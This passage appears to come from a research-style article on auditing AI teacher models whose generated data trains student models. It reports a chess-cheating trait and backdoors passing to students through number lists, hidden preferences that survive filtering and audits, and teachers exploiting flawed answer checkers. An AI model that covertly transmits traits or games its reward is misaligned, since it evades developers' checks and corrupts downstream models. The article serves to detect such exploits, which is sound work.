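| Tried to cheat at chess | Token probabilities | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The student needed token probabilities to learn the new skill, but text was enough to improve its letter counting, which it could already do a little. The backdoor also passed through sampled text, but that took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000. The student's rate of French answers reached 17.0% and then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Students of the chess teacher cheated far more often than control students, whose cheating rates never exceeded 7.3%, so training on numbers hadn't simply made the models behave worse.

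These results also suggest that a single steering vector can't fully explain the student's behavior. The researchers trained one directly on the random-network task, and it matched the student on ordinary test questions. But on inputs halfway between the training inputs, the vector explained only 11% of the variance, compared with 29% for the student.

### Consequences for a teacher rewarded by its student's results

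Nobody rewarded any of these teachers for what their students learned. Dubiński and colleagues optimised the chess teacher to cheat, but they didn't optimise it to write numbers that would make a student cheat. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that selects existing training examples to convey a hidden preference, but it scores the examples using the teacher's probabilities, without feedback from a student.

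The closest experiment is the QR-code one, in which a Llama teacher was rewarded for creating a hidden pattern in GPT-2's weights. It shows that a precise enough reward can work even when the teacher and student don't share a starting point, although the change was not a preference or skill. A more direct test would restrict a teacher to writing numbers, reward it for changing its student's favourite animal, and check whether the effect grows during training and spreads to other model families.

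The letter-counting result shows how a teacher could earn reward through such a channel. If the developer had rewarded that teacher for the student's measured gain in counting, its answers to unrelated instructions would have earned 32.5 points without any counting lessons. A sealed test set would confirm the gain. A fresh copy of the student trained on the same answers would also show it, because both copies share the teacher's starting weights. Training a different model on the answers is more revealing. When Dubiński and colleagues did this with a Nemotron model, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

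In SOAR, the channel is probably weak even though the teacher and student start out identical. The student trains for ten steps on 64 questions, while these experiments mostly used at least 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't cover the student's form of training, which rewards it for matching the teacher's answers instead of training it to imitate the teacher's text. The risk is greater when a student imitates large amounts of a teacher's writing.

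A trait can also pass to the student without affecting the reward. If a mathematics teacher model has picked up a habit of cheating, and the habit doesn't change its student's mathematics score, the reward won't train the teacher to stop passing it on, and a mathematics test won't detect it.

Filtering the data by meaning can't stop the transfer of traits, since the number lists had already passed such filters. Choosing a student from another model family reduces the transfer, provided the student trains on sampled text and not on token probabilities. Paraphrasing the data may also help, because Schrodi and colleagues found that it destroyed the signal. However, it matters which model does the paraphrasing. Blank and colleagues confirmed that a teacher instructed to love tigers could pass on the preference just by paraphrasing ordinary text.

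## Checking a trained teacher before its data are used

No single check catches every exploit, so a developer needs several. For example, neither reading the teacher's data nor testing the student on mathematics will reveal a preference hidden in lists of numbers. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computing, since rejecting a bad teacher early can save weeks of it.

1. **Search for copied test questions.** Compare every item in the data with the reward questions, the sealed test set and public benchmarks, and look for reworded copies as well as exact ones.
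2. **Read a random sample.** If 3% of the items have a fault, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Mix in items from the untrained teacher and hide the labels, so that readers don't go looking for faults in one group.
3. **Measure diversity.** Use samples of equal size from the trained and untrained teachers, because a larger sample usually contains more distinct questions. Nonsense can also be diverse, so a high score is reassuring only if the sample also reads well.
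4. **Score the existing student on sealed questions.** Mark the answers with a second program too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that the way software extracts the final answer can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.
5. **Retrain fresh students.** Start several copies from the original weights and train them on the final data.
6. **Retrain a student from another model family.** Choose training settings that suit the new model.
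7. **Shuffle the data, then separately add correct examples.** These tests look for codes in the order or choice of examples. Each needs its own group of students.
8. **Test abilities that the reward didn't measure.** The tests run quickly on students that already exist, but someone has to think of them and write them.

The last step should cover skills close to the subject as well as distant ones. In one experiment, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. The model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, collapsed, while its general knowledge and instruction-following stayed about the same. A test of only those general skills would not have shown the damage.

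If people will use the teacher directly, its own behaviour needs checking too. Macina and colleagues sorted their tutor's messages into 13 kinds of teaching move, which is how they noticed that it no longer set independent work. The tutor had also more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their answers, although this was not part of the reward.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a teacher model writes mathematics exercises, and its student's score on the reward questions rises from 40% to 52%. The developer then repeats the measurement under stricter conditions.

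| Student | Questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | Reward questions | 12 points |
| Original student | Sealed questions | 8 points |
| Fresh copy of the same model | Sealed questions | 5 points |
| Model from another family | Sealed questions | 3 points |

The drop from 12 to 8 suggests that the teacher overfitted to the reward questions, or that the developer picked a version that scored well on them by chance. The sealed questions might also be harder or cover other topics.

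The drop from 8 to 5 suggests that some of the gain depended on the original student's training history. That student may have had a lucky training run or picked up a code over many rounds. A harmless possibility is that it also learned from earlier lessons that are missing from the final data.

The drop from 5 to 3 suggests that the data suit one model family, but the second model may already have learned some of the material or learn poorly from this kind of practice.

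The 12-point gain can't be divided into 4 points from overfitting, 3 from luck, 2 from a fit to one family and 3 that were real, because the causes overlap and the points attributed to each depend on what the developer changes first. Suppose the fresh copy gains 6 points on the reward questions. If the developer changes the questions first, the gain falls from 12 to 8 and then to 5, so the questions seem to account for 4 points and the student for 3. If the developer changes the student first, the gain falls from 12 to 6 and then to 5, so the student seems to account for 6 points and the questions for 1. Testing every student on both sets of questions would reveal this overlap without any extra training.

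The starting scores also matter. If the second family's model began at 70%, its 3-point gain is a tenth of the 30 points it could have gained. The fresh copy began at 40%, so its 5-point gain is a twelfth of a possible 60. By that measure, the data worked better on the second family.

### Why another family may gain less

Model families can respond very differently to the same training, even when no teacher has adapted to any of them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often had no effect on the scores of Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues think the training amplified Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code.

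*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found similar results, but attributes them to contamination of Qwen's pretraining data. If that is right, a gain that disappears in another model family may be due more to the first student's pretraining than to the teacher.

Wrong answer keys can also affect model families differently. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. A teacher like SOAR's, which produces many wrong keys, could therefore help one student and harm another without having fitted its data to either.

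Closely related models can respond differently to the same training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved versions of the same OLMo-2 model on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the outcomes differed. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) replaced the model that wrote its training data. Qwen3-4B then scored 6.4 points lower on a function-calling test, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.2 points higher.

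A drop in a single model from another family is therefore weak evidence of an exploit. The evidence is stronger if that model learns well from real exercises and from the untrained teacher's exercises, but not from the trained teacher's.

### How many questions and runs a 3-point difference needs

A test needs enough questions to distinguish a small gain from luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the number as

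n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and v is the variance, across questions, of the gap between two students' scores. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With v = 1/9, which the paper considers reasonable, a 3-point difference needs 969 questions.

That figure leaves out the randomness in a model's answers. Under the paper's assumptions about this randomness, detecting the same difference takes about 3,900 questions if each student answers each question once, or 1,260 if each answers ten times and the developer averages the results. With 198 questions, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

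More questions can't remove luck in the training itself, so the developer also needs repeated runs. If σ is the standard deviation between independent runs and Δ is the difference to detect, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² runs.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation (σ) of about 5 points between runs. At that level, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per group, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99. The runs must be independent, because testing 44 saved versions from one run would measure variation within that run rather than between runs.

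The developer has to measure σ for the task at hand. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) trained models with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. The variance in accuracy was 0.07 on one language task and 18.22 on another. By the formula, detecting a 3-point difference would take 32 runs per group on the second task but only a couple on the first.

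SOAR would need 49 students per group to meet the requirement, because results from its promoted questions had a standard deviation of 5.3 points on MATH. Two groups would take about 9,400 GPU-hours, five or six times as much as training the teacher. This may be an overestimate, because the 5.3 points include differences between question sets as well as between students.

Few developers will pay for that, but they can report the uncertainty. With ten runs per group and a σ of 5, the 3-point gain in the invented case would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. The data could be doing anything from slightly harming the other family to helping it by about 7 points.

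All these runs test one teacher's data. Showing that the training method produces good teachers also requires testing several independently trained teachers, because even 40 students of one teacher provide evidence about only that teacher.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests ways to test the audit itself. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Another is a positive control, a known change that the audit should detect. For example, a developer could plant copied test questions in a spare dataset. The paper also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none, so nobody can choose the limit after seeing the result.

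### What to compare the data with

When a student model improves after training on the teacher's data, the developer can conclude little without knowing how much it would have improved after training on other material. A fair audit needs three comparisons, all using the same starting model, test questions and rule for when to stop training.

The first comparison is with the same amount of material from the untrained teacher. If a fresh student gains 5 points from the trained teacher's exercises and 4 from the untrained teacher's, the outer loop has added only 1 point.

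The second comparison is with the same amount of real data, which shows whether the developer needed a teacher. Sundaram and colleagues made this comparison for SOAR. The table gives the share of held-out problems that students solved within 32 attempts. Every student also trained on the hard problems.

| Added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| 128 questions from SOAR's teachers | 19.1% | 11.2% |
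| 128 real MATH questions | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| 128 real HARP questions | 23.0% | 8.7% |
| 6,750 real MATH questions | 22.0% | 16.2% |

On both tests, questions from SOAR's teachers trained students almost as well as 128 real MATH questions. On HARP, the teachers' questions worked better than real HARP questions. The best real data to compare against therefore aren't obvious, and a developer who tried only one source could make the teacher look better or worse than it is.

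The third comparison keeps training time equal, because a student may improve just from training longer. Sundaram and colleagues gave one group of students four times as many attempts at each hard problem, with no added questions. These students reached 12.4% on MATH, so extra computation alone didn't explain SOAR's gain.

Khan and colleagues ran a different control in *DataEnvGym*. They repeated a fraction of the data that GPT-4o had generated, so that the student trained on as many examples, counting repeats, as it would have with the full set. For mathematics, they used 10% of the data for 30 epochs instead of all of it for 3. For the other two tasks, they used 20% for 15 epochs.

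| Training | Questions about images (GQA) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.18% | 15.78% | 16.50% |
| Less data, more epochs | 42.79% | 13.98% | 15.00% |
| All the data, 3 epochs | 47.90% | 23.44% | 18.91% |

The repeated data made all three students worse than before training, while the full data improved them, so longer training can't explain the gains. But the control doesn't show that the teacher's choices mattered. The mathematics student trained on only about 75 problems, repeated 30 times, and may have memorised them. The smaller sets also came from the first round, before the teacher could respond to later mistakes.

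New data from a teacher that can't see the student's mistakes is a better test of those choices. In *DataEnvGym*, such data gave the mathematics student about half the full gain, but left the programming score at 16.50% and lowered the image score to 43.48%. The mathematics results should also be checked on a sealed test, because the researchers chose the best student using questions from the official test set and then reported its score on that same set.

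Another test, which takes almost no computing, is to compare the trained teacher with the original model given a good prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who checked published reinforcement learning results against official scores, argue that a trained model should at least beat this baseline. Otherwise, the training may only have taught it the answer format.

### Matching exploits to checks

| Exploit | Check most likely to reveal it | Innocent explanation of the same result |
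|---|---|---|
| Copying test questions | Text search, then newly written questions | Teacher and test drew on the same common exercises |
| Giving the answer in the prompt | New questions, with the teacher's message removed | The student needs the explanation as a reference |
| Repetitive or random-answer tasks | Reading a sample and measuring diversity | The subject is narrow, or the wording is clumsy |
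| Fitting the reward questions | Sealed questions | The sealed questions are harder |
| Relying on one student's history | Several fresh students | The original student had more lessons |
| Fitting one model's weights | A student from another family | The new model needs different settings or knows the material |
| A code in the order of examples | Shuffling | A good course builds from easy to hard |
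| A code in the choice of examples | Adding correct examples | The student forgets, or practises each item less |
| Passing on an unrelated trait | Testing behaviour against students of an untrained teacher | Any narrow training can shift behaviour |

Some exploits can pass all of these checks. The most likely kind takes advantage of a flaw in the marking. Gupta and Joshi mention an answer checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Students from any model family could learn to benefit from such a flaw. The gain would also appear on sealed questions marked by the same program, so only a different marking method would expose the flaw.

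Teaching that is too narrow can also pass if the sealed questions are as narrow as the reward questions, and a harmful trait can pass if nobody thinks to test for it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a deliberately hidden preference reached students from several model families despite filtering and paraphrasing, and that later audits of the students detected it only sometimes.

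### Retraining, discarding or narrowing the claim

The developer should retrain the teacher when the reward is at fault. If the gain on the reward questions kept rising while the gain on the sealed questions stayed flat, more data from that teacher will have the same problem. Retraining with a larger question pool or stopping earlier may fix it. If the material is repetitive or the answers are random, the developer needs to change the reward formula before retraining.

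If students pick up an unexplained behaviour that students of the untrained teacher don't share, it is safer to discard the whole dataset. Removing only the suspicious items may not help, because the source of the behaviour may be spread through all the data. The developer should also discard the students trained on that data. Copied test questions are easier to deal with, since the developer can delete them, train new students and measure how much of the gain remains.

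If the gain is real but limited, a narrower claim is enough. In the invented case, suppose enough runs confirm the fresh copies' 5-point gain, and students of the untrained teacher gain only 1 point. The developer could then say that the data improve this model by about 5 points on this kind of problem. The developer should drop the 12-point figure and shouldn't advertise the data for other models until enough runs support the 3-point gain.

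If the developer retrains the teacher after a failed audit, the next audit needs new sealed questions and, ideally, a new model family. A developer who keeps revising the teacher until it passes the same audit is using that audit as a reward.
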